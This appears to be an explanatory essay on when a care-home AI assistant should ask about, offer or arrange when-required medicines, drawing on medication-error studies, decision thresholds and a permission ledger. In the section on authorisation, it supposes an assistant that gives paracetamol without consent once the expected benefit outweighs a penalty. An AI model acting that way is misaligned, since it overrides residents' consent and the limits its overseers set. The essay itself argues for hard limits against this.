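- **Pharmacies** worked with prescriptions and administration records that disagreed, and packs that were hard to fill and label.
- **Care staff** had most of the day's medicines to give in the morning, when they also had most of their other work. People interrupted them frequently, and some worked 12-hour shifts.
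- **Records** were often inaccurate, and staff passed on much of the information by word of mouth.

Nobody took responsibility for the whole system. Barber and colleagues warn that hindsight will have biased these accounts, but later surveys support the complaint about interruptions. *Medication administration in aged care facilities* reports 1.2 to 7.2 interruptions an hour during medicines rounds.

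This is a problem for a care assistant that calls a carer whenever it infers a need. A call about one resident's hip could interrupt the carer while she is counting out another resident's tablets. If the interruption caused a mistake, the assistant's record would still show a successful offer, and the mistake, if anyone noticed it, would appear under someone else's name.

### Errors caught by a barcode scanner

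*Errors and the inappropriate use of medicines in UK care homes* (2022), a systematic review, found 17 studies published between January 2008 and February 2021. Some counted residents and others counted doses, and only CHUMS scored potential harm with a validated tool. According to the review, the numbers should be treated as a guide to how often errors occur. Published international rates of administration error run from 7.1% to 42% of opportunities, so the CHUMS figure is near the bottom of the range.

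*Medication administration errors for older people in long-term residential care* (Szczepura, Wild and Nelson, 2011) reports the largest count in UK homes. Staff in 13 homes scanned a barcode for the resident and another for the medicine before giving each dose. The device warned them at once if the resident, medicine, time or dose was wrong. Over three months, it recorded 188,249 attempts to give medicines to 345 residents and raised 2,289 warnings.

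| What staff were about to do | Warnings | Per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Give a four-hourly medicine too early | 1,021 | 54 |
| Give another medicine at the wrong time | 586 | 31 |
| Give a medicine on the wrong day | 359 | 19 |
| Give a medicine to the wrong resident | 233 | 12 |
| Give a medicine that the prescriber had stopped | 90 | 5 |
| All | 2,289 | 122 |

The total of 1.2% is not comparable with the 8.4% in CHUMS, because the barcode count left out omissions and a scanner can't detect whether a resident used her inhaler properly. Some warnings may not have prevented an error, since a carer might have noticed the mistake before handing over the tablet. Staff went ahead despite a warning 142 times, and the device had no data for 12% of administrations. Szczepura and colleagues disclose that a grant from a company, Pharmacy Plus, supported two of the three researchers, although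 an independent academic team designed the study.

Staff knew little about these near misses. Before the scanners arrived, 12 of 41 staff said they were aware of any in their home, and none of the 12 nurses who answered did. The scanners then recorded at least one potential error for 98% of nursing-home residents in three months. In the survey, 43 of 45 people blamed interruptions and nobody blamed a lack of training. They may have been wrong about training, because *Medication administration in aged care facilities* pooled five studies and found that teaching by pharmacists cut the odds of an administration error by 63%.

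### What one more dose adds

Each additional dose gives someone another chance to make one of these mistakes. The most common mistake in the barcode study, trying to give a dose too early, is especially relevant to the woman in the hallway. The researchers found attempts to give medicines such as paracetamol to residents who had already had them within the past four hours. The rate of 54 per 10,000 attempts understates the risk for such medicines, because most of the attempts may have involved tablets that people take once or twice a day. If one attempt in ten involved a four-hourly medicine, about 5% of those attempts would have been too early.

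Doses given on the wrong day often resulted from poor handovers. One person had given the day's dose, and another, sometimes an agency worker who did not know the resident, tried to give it again. An assistant that can offer doses adds another way for this to happen. If the last dose is missing from the record, the assistant may offer the next one too early, and a carer who trusts its calculation may bring the dose.

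Staff also tried to give a medicine to the wrong person about once in 800 attempts, even though they could see the resident's face. An assistant that identifies people by the room they are in would misidentify a confused resident whenever she lay down in her neighbour's bed.

Suppose an assistant's offers lead to one extra dose per resident per week in a home with 40 residents, or 2,080 doses a year. If the barcode rates applied, roughly 18 of these would be too early, on the wrong day or for the wrong person before any check. CHUMS suggests a higher figure when every kind of error except omissions is counted. It found 59 such errors in about 1,320 doses given, or one in 22, though some involved inhalers, which are harder to use than tablets.

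Most such errors would do little harm, and leaving a painful hip untreated is harmful too. But the decision to give any dose should take into account the risk of error as well as the drug's side effects. That risk is also a reason to treat an offer that leads to a dose as more than a conversation.

### Comparing an assistant with people

Trained staff make errors in several per cent of doses, so it would be unreasonable to demand that an assistant make none. It should do at least as well as staff in similar homes have been measured to do, but the comparison is fair only if errors are counted the same way for both. Yorkshire & Humber AHSN's *Medicines Safety in Care Homes Report March 2020* (2020) calls errors in care homes "grossly under-reported", and *Medication administration in aged care facilities* found that some staff did not report errors because they feared punishment. If a company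 compared its machine's complete logs with a home's incident forms, the machine would therefore look worse than it was. Counting only the errors that the machine recognised would have the opposite effect.

Even a perfect count of administration errors would not show whether carers recognised what residents needed, which is what matters most here. Both CHUMS and the barcode study defined an error as a departure from the prescription, so neither would record one if a carer gave the woman paracetamol, within its limits, when all she needed was the toilet. The 2022 review describes carers who gave when-required antipsychotics to manage agitation, especially during medicines rounds, and many of those doses could have matched the prescription exactly. Staff also miss a good deal of pain in residents with dementia. The human baseline for recognising a need therefore has to be measured separately,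 and it is probably worse than the baseline for giving medicines as prescribed.

The carers an assistant is compared with should also have good tools, because an assistant that makes fewer errors than a tired carer with a paper chart may not make fewer than the same carer with a scanner. By 2019, 84% of American long-term care facilities kept electronic records of the medicines they gave, according to *Exploring Australian pharmacists’ experiences with the electronic National Residential Medication Chart*.

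Evidence on how much the tools help is mixed, and the clearest results come from hospitals. Administration errors fell by 53% after a French geriatric unit introduced a dispensing robot and automated cabinets, according to *Effect of automated drug distribution systems on medication error rates*. *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning* reports a smaller fall, from 19.5% of administrations to 15.8%, in a Dutch hospital that combined automated dispensing with barcodes. Neither study had a control group, so other changes on the wards could explain some of the improvement.

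Newer research in care homes has measured outcomes other than errors. Au-Doung, Chau and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of an Electronic Medication Management System in 41 Residential Care Homes*, filmed staff in six of the Hong Kong homes before and after they switched to electronic records. After the switch, staff gave 16 doses in ten minutes, up from 9, and rated their own competence more highly. The study did not count errors, and working faster could have made them more or less frequent.

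Workload matters because residents take a lot of medicines. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Care home prescribing increases over four years, NHS data show* (2026) reports that 22% of older care-home residents with a prescription in England were on ten or more medicines in 2024/25, up from 19% four years earlier. An assistant can't correct a poor prescription, and if it follows the record faithfully, it will carry out the prescriber's mistakes.

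Holland and colleagues tested a more direct remedy in the CHIPPS trial, whose analysis included 876 residents. For six months, pharmacists who could prescribe each spent about four hours a week looking after about 20 residents. They made 566 clinical changes, two-thirds of which stopped a drug or reduced its dose. At the end, a score for the load of sedating and related drugs was 17% lower than in the control group.

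Falls did not clearly change. The intervention group had more falls than the control group, 1.55 per resident against 1.26, but its residents had also fallen more often before the trial. After adjustment, its fall rate was 0.91 times that of the control group (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.26), which is consistent with either a useful reduction or a moderate increase. Six months may have been too short to show an effect, and only 148 of the changes reduced the risk of falling. CHIPPS did not measure medication errors, but a company that showed its assistant had improved residents' medicines would still need separate evidence to claim that fewer residents fell.

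### When a machine repeats its mistake

A sceptic could accept all these figures and still object to comparing averages. A tired carer who miscounts one resident's tablets will probably count the next resident's correctly, but software with a wrong rule will make the same mistake every night for every resident to whom the rule applies.

HSSIB's *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration* (2026), from England's health safety investigators, describes a similar problem in a hospital. A four-year-old girl received ten times the intended dose of an anti-clotting drug on five occasions in one weekend, and a scan then showed a new bleed in her brain. The hospital had adapted software set up for adults without clearly understanding the hazards.

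In another case, hospital systems listed penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, a different drug that appears near penicillin in alphabetical menus. Some patients were then prescribed penicillin-based antibiotics, and at least one death was reported. Each wrong entry could have been an ordinary slip, but the menus made the same slip likely in many hospitals. A pharmacist reported the problem in 2019, and the national alert came in 2025.

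The size of this danger depends on how long a fault goes unnoticed. As an invented example, suppose a group of homes gives 10,000 when-required doses a month, and staff make an error in 1% of them. An assistant makes random errors in only 0.2%, but it is updated monthly, and one update in 50 contains a fault that causes errors in 30% of doses until someone finds it.

| | Errors in a normal month | Errors in a month with a fault | Long-run monthly average |
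|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 100 | Not applicable | 100 |
| Assistant, fault found after a month | 20 | About 3,000 | 80 |
| Assistant, fault found after a day | 20 | About 120 | 22 |

The assistant has the better average in both cases, but few homes would accept a month with 3,000 errors to get it. Repetition also makes each error more dangerous, because the same resident may get the wrong dose several nights in a row. A trial that lasted a few months could easily miss the faulty update.

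People repeat mistakes too, which weakens the objection in one respect. In CHUMS, 75% of the monitoring errors occurred in one of the three areas, where nearly a third of the medicines that required monitoring were not being monitored. The odds of a dispensing error were almost three times as high with one type of pharmacy pack as with another. Such habits can last for years, whereas a software company can correct a faulty rule everywhere at once if someone reports it.

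HSSIB found only 127 reports in the national incident database attributing incidents to this kind of software, and many were too vague to show what had gone wrong. It also cites evidence that the same manufacturer's product varied markedly between hospitals in how well it stopped dangerous prescriptions, depending on how each hospital had set it up. A good result in one care home would therefore not guarantee the same result in another.

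The best protection against an assistant's mistake is a check that would not repeat it. In the barcode study, the pharmacy managed the data outside the home, and staff scanned each medicine just before giving it. This kind of scanning could prevent a fourth dose of paracetamol that the assistant had wrongly offered, but not if a carer had never recorded the third, because the scanner and the assistant would both be using the same incomplete record.

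## Setting the thresholds for asking, offering and giving

The assistant can only estimate why the woman in the hallway is up. Perhaps there is a 40% chance that her hip hurts. Its designers have to decide in advance how high that estimate must be before the assistant speaks to her or anyone gives her a painkiller. The threshold for each action depends on how much it would help her if the guess is right and harm her if it is wrong.

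### The rule for giving

The simplest case is one in which someone gives her a medicine without consulting her. Five quantities matter:

- **p** is the probability that she needs it, which the assistant estimates from signs, records and her answers.
- **b** is the good it does her if she needs it.
- **h** is the harm it does whether or not she needs it, such as the falls and morning confusion that sleeping tablets can cause.
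- **e** is the chance that something goes wrong with the dose, for which the care-home error studies give a rough figure.
- **m** is the average harm when something does go wrong.

She benefits only if she needs the medicine, so the benefit is worth p × b on average. She runs the risk of harm every time. Giving it therefore makes sense only if

p × b > h + em

and dividing both sides by b gives the action threshold:

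p > (h + em) / b

If the harm is as large as the benefit, the threshold reaches 1, and even certainty about the need doesn't justify acting. Giving her the tablet would be a bad choice even if she were wide awake and desperate for sleep.

The table applies the rule to three things that someone might bring her. The numbers are illustrative and all use the same arbitrary unit, so a benefit of 10 is worth twice a benefit of 5. The error column assumes that one dose in 20 goes wrong, with an average harm of 4 for paracetamol and 20 for the sleeping tablet.

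| | Benefit if needed (b) | Harm either way (h) | Expected harm from errors (em) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Paracetamol | 5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Sleeping tablet | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0.7 |

The estimate of the sleeping tablet's benefit is generous, given that a sedative adds about 25 minutes of sleep. Even with that estimate, nobody should give her the tablet if the assistant is 60% sure that she wants to sleep and can't, because the expected benefit is 6 and the expected harm is 7. For paracetamol, the expected benefit at 40% is 2, well above the harm of 0.5.

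Pauker and Kassirer introduced this kind of threshold to medicine in 1975, for doctors who must decide on a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. The two formulas agree, but a programmer could easily confuse b with B, which already has the harms subtracted. For the sleeping tablet, B is 10 − 7 = 3 and H is 7, so the threshold is again 0.7. If the programmer entered 10 for B, the threshold would be 0.41, and the assistant would approve the tablet at 60%. Felder and Mayrhofer (2017), in *Threshold analysis*, extended the model to treatments that may fail, which is a precedent for the error term.

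The 1975 model makes some assumptions that a care assistant can't always rely on. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, list them. The patient has one possible illness, an effective treatment exists, and treating her carries the same cost whether or not she is ill. A sedative breaks the last of these, because it is more dangerous for a woman who is up because she is delirious or needs the toilet than for one who is simply sleepless. If the harm is 6 when she needs the tablet and 9 when she doesn't, the threshold becomes

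(9 + 1) / (10 + 9 − 6) = 0.77

The rule also leaves out the harm of disturbing her. Adding 0.5 for the interruption raises the threshold to 0.2 for paracetamol, 0.75 for the sleeping tablet and 0.275 for water. Water now needs stronger evidence than paracetamol, which seems right, since few people want to be disturbed at three in the morning about a drink they probably don't need.

### The rule for offering

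An offer differs from a dose because she can refuse it, and because her answer is evidence about what she needs. Let a be the chance that she accepts, q the probability that she needs the medicine if she accepts it, and c the cost of interrupting her. An offer is worth making only if

a × (qb − h − em) > c

She gets the benefits and harms in the brackets only if she accepts, but she bears the cost of the interruption either way.

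At a 60% probability of need, the sleeping tablet failed the rule for giving, but offering it can still be worthwhile if her acceptance is strong enough evidence that she needs it. Suppose that she accepts half the time and that the interruption subtracts 0.5 from the offer's value. If her acceptance raises the probability of need to 90%, the offer is worth 0.5 × (9 − 7) − 0.5 = +0.5. If she is equally likely to accept whether or not she needs the tablet, her acceptance leaves the probability at 60%, and the offer does more harm than good, with a value of 0.5 × (6 − 7) − 0.5 = −1.

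Nobody has measured this for sleeping tablets in care homes. On these figures, the offer would be worth making only if a designer were more than two-thirds sure that her acceptance is informative. This supports the rule in her care plan, which lets the assistant pass on her request for the tablet but not raise the subject.

A designer can't choose a and q independently, because both depend on how often she accepts the tablet when she needs it and when she doesn't. The favourable case above assumes she accepts it on 75% of the nights she needs it and 12.5% of the nights she doesn't. At a 60% probability of need, she needs and accepts the tablet on 45% of nights, and accepts it without needing it on 5%, so a = 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5 and q = 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9.

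### Two thresholds for each medicine

An assistant that can ask before acting needs two probability thresholds, one for asking and a higher one for acting without asking. Horvitz worked out how to set them for office software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). LookOut, a Microsoft Research prototype, read a person's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to arrange a meeting. It then did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar without asking. Horvitz assigned each option one value for when the user wanted to arrange a meeting and another for when they didn't. Asking usually bothers the user less than an unwanted action but helps slightly less than a wanted one, so it is the best choice in the middle range of probabilities.

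Medicine has a close parallel. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer set a lower threshold, below which a doctor should withhold treatment, and an upper one, above which the doctor should treat without further tests. A test is worthwhile only between the two. The care assistant's equivalent of a test is asking the woman in the hallway a question.

The table shows both thresholds for her two medicines. The calculations include a penalty of 0.5 for disturbing her, whether the assistant offers the medicine or someone simply gives it, and assume that she gets the medicine whenever she accepts.

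| | Accepts when she needs it | Accepts when she doesn't | Offering beats silence above | Giving beats offering above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paracetamol | 70% | 10% | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Sleeping tablet | 75% | 12.5% | 0.44 | 0.89 |

For the sleeping tablet, asking is the better choice over a wide range, because a mistake does a lot of harm and her answer prevents many mistakes. For paracetamol the range is narrow, and above it the calculation favours giving her the tablets without asking, which is an uncomfortable result. At a probability of 40%, giving them is worth 1.0 after allowing for the interruption, and offering them is worth only 0.73. Offering is worth less because she sometimes refuses when her hip hurts, and the calculation treats each of those refusals as a loss. If she accepted on only half of the painful nights, offering would not be the best choice at any probability.

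An assistant that simply maximised expected benefit would therefore learn to stop asking about the safer medicine, paracetamol. But she has the right to refuse any dose, even unwisely, so the assistant must offer paracetamol and get her consent before giving it, even when it passes the threshold for giving by a wide margin. The assistant can still use the calculation to decide whether an offer is worth her time.

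These thresholds depend on context. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when a person is deep in another task, which raises the threshold. If the woman were asleep, for example, and the harm of disturbing her were 2 instead of 0.5, the assistant would have to be 64% sure she was in pain, instead of 17%, before offering paracetamol.

### Waiting, and asking without offering

The comparison so far gives silence a value of zero. Tang and colleagues include the option of speaking later in the value of silence, so an agent should intervene only if doing so now is better than waiting and deciding again.

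Suppose a home did permit the assistant to offer the sleeping tablet, and that on three nights in ten she goes back to bed and falls asleep within ten minutes. If she didn't need the tablet on those nights, waiting ten minutes avoids a pointless interruption each time, and sometimes a pointless sedative. Offering at once has a value of 0.5. Offering after the wait has a value of about 0.9, minus the harm of ten more minutes awake. Waiting is therefore better unless that harm exceeds about 0.4, as it might if she is in severe pain.

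The assistant can also ask how she is without mentioning a medicine. Tang and colleagues show that the information from a question has no value if no answer could change what happens next. Suppose she has already had three doses of paracetamol in 24 hours. "Does your hip hurt?" is still worth asking if a "yes" would lead to a warm pack and a message to the carer. If the assistant could do neither, the question would only wake her further. Tang and colleagues do allow that a question can have some value as courtesy, and a lonely person may be glad of it.

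### When acceptance stands in for need

*PRISM*, the method for deciding when an agent should speak, sets its threshold on acceptance. It charges a cost, C_FA, for a false alarm, in which the agent speaks and the user declines. It charges another, C_FN, for missed help, in which the agent stays silent although the user needed help and would have accepted it. The average costs are

speaking: (1 − p_accept) × C_FA

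silence: p_accept × p_need × C_FN

The agent speaks if speaking costs no more than silence, which rearranges to

p_accept ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN)

If missing a need is twice as bad as a false alarm and the probability of need is 60%, *PRISM* offers help only when the user is at least 45% likely to accept it. At a 10% probability of need, the threshold rises to 83%. This is reasonable for the coding, writing and everyday tasks on which the researchers tested *PRISM*, since a user can usually ignore a poor suggestion or undo it after accepting it.

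The 83% acceptance threshold fails for medicines because its derivation counts no harm once the user accepts, even if the tablet she takes is harmful. A resident who accepts 95% of offers and has a 10% chance of needing a sleeping tablet clears the threshold, so the assistant offers her one. If she is equally likely to accept whether or not she needs the tablet, the offer's value under the offering rule is 0.95 × (1 − 7) − 0.5 = −6.2.

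Raising the penalty for a false alarm would not solve this, because the penalty applies only when the user declines. For someone who never declines, *PRISM*'s rule recommends speaking however high the penalty is. This flaw most exposes residents whose acceptance means least, such as people with advanced dementia who agree to anything.

*PRISM* also multiplies the probabilities of need and acceptance as if they were unrelated, the same assumption that made the offer of the sleeping tablet worth −1. Its results show that willingness to accept help is a poor guide to need. When the researchers removed the estimate of need and relied on acceptance alone, the false-alarm rate was 62.5%.

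Anyone who uses the formula should also test it with a few numbers. The threshold should fall as need rises, but *PRISM* also gives a version in odds, in which the ratio is inverted. An appendix describes an implementation in which the threshold rises with need, from 17% to 55% in the example above. An assistant built that way would have the highest threshold for speaking to the people who most needed help.

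### A ledger of permissions

Tang and colleagues keep permission out of the calculation. Their agent estimates need, mood and willingness, but it looks up permission in a "permission ledger", a record of what the agent may do, to what, for what purpose and until when. They call the ledger "protocol state, not a model guess".

For the woman in the hallway, one entry might let the assistant offer paracetamol for pain in her right hip until her four-week review. This is the standing permission from her care plan in a form that software can check. The entry doesn't cover giving her the tablets, so the assistant calls a carer if she accepts. If she says her back hurts, the assistant can tell the carer, but it can't use the hip entry to offer her paracetamol.

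The ledger changes only when someone verifiably grants, alters or withdraws a permission. Suppose she has accepted paracetamol on each of the last 20 nights. The assistant may estimate that she will accept tonight and use that estimate to decide whether an offer is worthwhile. But inferred willingness never counts as permission, so the assistant must still ask before giving her paracetamol on the twenty-first night. If she says "just bring them every night", that becomes a permission only once someone has verified it, for example by going over it with her the next day and recording her agreement.

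The survey applies the same standard of verification to withdrawing a permission as to granting one. A care home should verify withdrawals less strictly. If a resident says "stop asking me about my hip" at three in the morning, the assistant should stop at once and let staff check during the day whether she meant it permanently. A mistaken withdrawal could leave her in pain for a night, but a carer can still respond, whereas a mistaken grant could let the assistant override her wishes.

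Tang and colleagues make authorisation a hard constraint because the expected benefit of acting could outweigh a penalty. The agent may ask for permission but cannot act without it. Designers might prefer a penalty, so that one formula covers everything. Suppose they deduct 1 point whenever the assistant gives paracetamol without asking. At a 40% chance of pain, the assistant offers it. Once it is more than about 81% sure the person is in pain, the expected benefit exceeds the deduction and it gives the drug without asking. A larger deduction would prevent this only until somebody raised the figure for the benefit of pain relief.

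The model adds a second hard constraint, for severe harm. It rules out an action if the probability of a loss above some limit exceeds a tolerance that the designers have set. For example, a tolerance of 10 extra falls per 10,000 doses would allow a sleeping tablet for the steadier of the two residents in the earlier estimate, at about 3, but exclude it for the frailer one, at about 16, however large the benefit. The model also limits the total burden of repeated actions, which would matter in a home where each interruption seemed justified but the assistant made six of them a night.

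The assistant would therefore check the ledger, the dose limits and the severe-harm limit before calculating whether an offer was worth making. It should skip this sequence when the home's rules already require a response, such as when she is on the floor and not answering.

### Harms that share no scale

A nurse might object to setting thresholds at all, because they compare hip pain, morning grogginess, a fracture and the annoyance of being spoken to at night, and no instrument measures all of these in the same unit. Gouvernet and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs harms and benefits in the same unit and assumes that a person can rank every possible outcome, although people are poor at handling probabilities and find it hard to put values on outcomes.

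Horvitz points out that designers or users can set a threshold directly, without first putting numbers on the benefits and harms, but any threshold they choose implies a set of values. Suppose a cautious home requires its assistant to be 90% sure that a resident is in pain before anyone gives paracetamol. Of every ten doses given at 90% certainty, nine would go to people in pain and one to someone who wasn't. The rule makes sense only if that one unnecessary dose does as much harm as the other nine do good. Few nurses would say that of paracetamol within its dose limits, and writing out the numbers makes the disagreement easy to see.

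*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (Jacobs, Keter and colleagues, 2023) describes a practical way to get such values from a group. Participants list and discuss the harms of acting wrongly and of wrongly failing to act, then each person distributes 100 points among those harms. The threshold is the share of points given to the harms of acting wrongly. The illustrative figures for the woman's medicines would result if a panel gave 10 points to an unnecessary dose of paracetamol and 90 to untreated pain; for the sleeping tablet, 70 to an unnecessary tablet and 30 to a sleepless night.

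The researchers tried this with 95 postgraduate students, nearly all of them doctors. Four groups considered when to treat a patient for drug-resistant tuberculosis and settled on thresholds between 50% and 53%, although one had started at 61% before it repeated the weighing. Two groups that considered a change of HIV treatment disagreed more, at 24% and about 42%. When students instead judged descriptions of individual tuberculosis patients, their decisions implied a threshold of 36%, so the threshold depends on how people are asked as well as on who is asked.

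The students accepted the group results as reasonable, but Jacobs and colleagues describe several biases that would probably recur in a care home. Participants gave extra weight to vivid stories about patients and argued strongly for avoiding deaths that were unlikely. A carer who once found a resident on the floor with a broken hip may want to give most of the points to the sleeping tablet, so the facilitator should remind the panel that an extra hip fracture is far rarer than morning confusion. Jacobs and colleagues also say that patients should take part in later studies, which in a care home means residents and their relatives.

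A panel's average may still be wrong for a particular resident. Djulbegovic and colleagues show how much individual values can matter, using rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding. A patient who minds a bleed as much as a clot should take it if the risk of another clot is above 5.9%, while one who would tolerate 22 bleeds to avoid a clot should take it if that risk is above 0.3%. Both preferences come from research on real patients. Residents may differ in the same way about a sleeping aid, as one may dread feeling foggy when her grandchildren visit at ten, while her neighbour may accept any amount of fogginess in order to sleep. LookOut let users set the values or the thresholds themselves, and a resident who can do this should have the same choice, within the limits of her prescription.

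Doctors also object that a good decision can still turn out badly, and Gouvernet and colleagues find that people accept these methods more readily for populations than for individual patients. The objection is weaker for an assistant, because it applies its rule to many residents on many nights, and a home can judge the rule by its overall results. Everyone involved still has to consider the individual resident.

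### Checking invented numbers

The values in these examples are invented, so the table shows whether the conclusions hold for other values. It halves and doubles each input, first one at a time and then all together, in the combinations that lower and raise the threshold most.

| | Threshold | One input halved or doubled | All inputs halved or doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.025 | 0.0125 to 0.05 | 0.006 to 0.1 |
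| Paracetamol | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.025 to 0.4 |
| Sleeping tablet | 0.7 | 0.35 to 1.4 | 0.175 to 2.8 |

The conclusion about paracetamol holds even if the inputs are fairly inaccurate. A 40% chance of pain is above the threshold for giving it unless every input is wrong by a factor of two in the unfavourable direction, and even then 40% would equal the threshold. The conclusion about the sleeping tablet is more sensitive to errors. Halving the tablet's harm or doubling its benefit would make it acceptable at a 60% chance of need, while halving its benefit would rule it out even for a woman who certainly needed it.

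Trial results provide another check on the threshold for the sleeping tablet. Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a version of the threshold that divides the number of patients treated for each one who benefits by the number treated for each one harmed. In the trials that Glass and colleagues pooled, those numbers were 13 and 6. If a side effect matters as much as better sleep, the threshold is 13 / 6, or about 2.2. Because this is above 1, even complete certainty about the need would not be enough. To bring the threshold down to 0.7, a side effect would have to matter only about a third as much as better sleep. That weighting is defensible for a dry mouth or mild drowsiness, but hard to defend for confusion in someone who already has dementia. Both trial numbers also describe whole courses of treatment, not single tablets.

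Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome twice, which is easy to do with the sleeping tablet. If p is the probability that she wants to sleep and can't, then b should be the average benefit to such people, including the many whom the tablet doesn't help. If p is the probability that the tablet would work, b should be the benefit when it does. A designer who used the first p with the second b would overestimate the value of every dose.

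A fragile result is a reason to give the decision to someone with more information, rather than to calculate the threshold more precisely. The prescriber knows the woman's history, and a carer can see how steadily she is walking, so either can narrow the range in a way the assistant can't.

For paracetamol, the least reliable number is p. If pain caused only 5% of her wakings instead of 20%, the same flag would indicate a 12% chance of pain instead of 40%. That is below the 17% at which an offer becomes worthwhile, so the assistant should stay quiet and keep watching. A home can measure how often pain wakes her by recording, each time a carer goes to her at night, whether her hip hurt.

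## Making the offer, and responding to refusal, silence or danger

At three in the morning, the woman in the hallway has had no paracetamol since lunchtime. The assistant estimates a 40% chance that her hip hurts, and her care plan allows an offer. The wording of the offer matters because the case for making it depends on her answer revealing something about what she needs.

An open question is a better start than a leading one. "What's got you up?" lets her mention the toilet or a bad dream, whereas "Does your hip hurt?" suggests an answer. If she doesn't name a cause, the assistant can then ask about the hip. If she says it hurts, the assistant might say, "You can have paracetamol for your hip if you'd like some. Or I can ask for a warm pack, or leave you in peace." This tells her what the medicine is and what it's for, and makes refusing an ordinary answer. A woman who has lost words after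 a stroke may need one yes-or-no question at a time, or two cards to point at.

The assistant should not tell her that it is time for her tablets, because no dose is due, or that her doctor wants her to take them, because the doctor has only said that she may. A kind motive does not make either lie acceptable. Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, surveyed ordinary adults and ethics experts about a robot that sorts pills with an older person. Ordinary adults' choices and most of the ethical theories the experts applied tended to disfavor deception, even when the older person was doing the task badly.

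Advice from a familiar device also influences people. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the ethics code of Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ and employs two of the paper's seven authors. In the code, the company acknowledges that users often trust and follow ElliQ's unprompted recommendations. Saying "I think you should take something" could therefore persuade a woman who would have refused a neutral offer. Under the code, ElliQ should also notice who else is present before it discusses medical details. In a care home, that includes a neighbour whose door is open.

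The way a machine moves can also put pressure on someone. In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) showed videos to four people in their 70s and 80s. The videos featured a cabinet with motorised drawers and a cart that carries things around the home. The participants wanted the furniture to ask before it closed a drawer or moved, partly to avoid injuries. They welcomed initiative when their hands were full and in routines such as taking medication. Two liked the idea of the medicine drawer opening by itself at medication time, with a spoken reminder.

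Four people watching videos can't represent older adults in general, and the doses they discussed were already due. With a when-required medicine, an open drawer would hint that she ought to take something. The drawer should stay shut until she says yes, and she should still be able to change her mind when the tablets arrive.

### Asking once

Repeating an offer makes a yes less informative. The table assumes, as in the earlier threshold calculation, that she accepts paracetamol 70% of the time when her hip hurts and 10% of the time when it doesn't. It also assumes that each answer is independent of the last.

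| Her answers so far | Chance that her hip hurts |
|---|---|
| No offer yet | 40% |
| Yes | 82% |
| No | 18% |
| No, then yes | 61% |
| No, no | 7% |
| No, no, then yes | 34% |

If the person accepts help only on the third offer, the assistant should be less confident that she is in pain than it was before the first offer. Her answers aren't independent of each other. She may say yes just to stop the repeated offers, which would make a late acceptance even weaker evidence of pain. Her pain may also have worsened between offers, which would make the acceptance stronger evidence.

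After one refusal, the chance that she is in pain is barely above 17%, the threshold at which an offer is worthwhile. One offer is therefore enough unless something changes, for example if she starts to limp or cries out as she sits down. If she says "not yet" rather than "no", the assistant can ask when to come back. A home might also limit the total number of approaches in a day, as Intuition Robotics does for ElliQ.

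### People who agree to everything

Some people say yes out of politeness or confusion, or because they didn't hear the question. Not hearing is especially likely at night, when a hearing aid may be out. A carer can check by asking about the same thing in opposite ways, for example "Is your hip sore?" and, a little later, "Is your hip comfortable?" If the person says yes to both, neither answer is much use. The carer can also offer a choice between a warm pack and a drink, as long as the order changes from night to night, because some people repeat whatever they heard last.

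The assistant can also look at how often she accepts harmless things. Suppose people like her usually turn down a third of offers of a blanket, a drink or some music. At that rate, she would accept ten in a row only about 1.7% of the time, so ten acceptances would be reason to suspect that she agrees to everything. She may just like what she was offered, so a carer should look into it. The assistant should never offer a medicine as a test. If the suspicion is right, the assistant should stop treating her yes as evidence of pain and call someone to look at her before it mentions paracetamol.

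### A robot that learned when to accept a refusal

Susan Anderson, a philosopher, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, built the best-known system for deciding what a robot should do when a patient refuses medicine. *Robot Be Good*, in Scientific American, describes how they programmed it into Nao, a small humanoid robot that can walk to a patient, bring the medicine, remind her to take it and email an overseer, usually a doctor. The robot has three duties: to make sure she gets the benefit of the medicine, prevent harm from missing it, and respect her autonomy. Reminding her too often or reporting her too soon violates the duty to respect her autonomy.

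The Andersons scored each possible action on each duty from −2, a serious violation, to +2, full satisfaction. They started with a related dilemma, in which a patient rejects a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. This dilemma had 18 possible cases. The Andersons took the right answers from a book by two biomedical ethicists and assumed that other ethicists would agree.

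They gave a learning program four of the cases, along with the same four reversed as examples of wrong choices. The program began with a rule that made every action better than every other, then added conditions until the rule fitted all the right choices and none of the wrong ones. The final rule also gave the expected answer in the other 14 cases. Under the rule, as Hooker and Kim quote it in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, a health worker should challenge a decision that "isn't fully autonomous" if accepting it would involve any violation of the duty to avoid harm, or a severe violation of the duty to benefit the patient.

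One of the Andersons' cases resembles that of the woman in the hallway. A doctor has prescribed a medicine for a set time that will make the patient a little more comfortable. The robot reminds her, and she doesn't want it. Hooker and Kim set out the scores like this:

| Action | Avoiding harm | Providing benefit | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the overseer | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |

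Accepting her refusal does no harm and loses little benefit, so the robot does not notify anyone. If missing the medicine could harm her, "don't notify" would score below zero on harm. The two versions of the rule then differ on whether the robot should report a competent woman. Under the quoted version, it may challenge her only if her decision is not fully autonomous. The later version, in Scientific American, assumes a competent adult but drops that condition, so a robot designed to follow it would report her even if her refusal was clear-headed.

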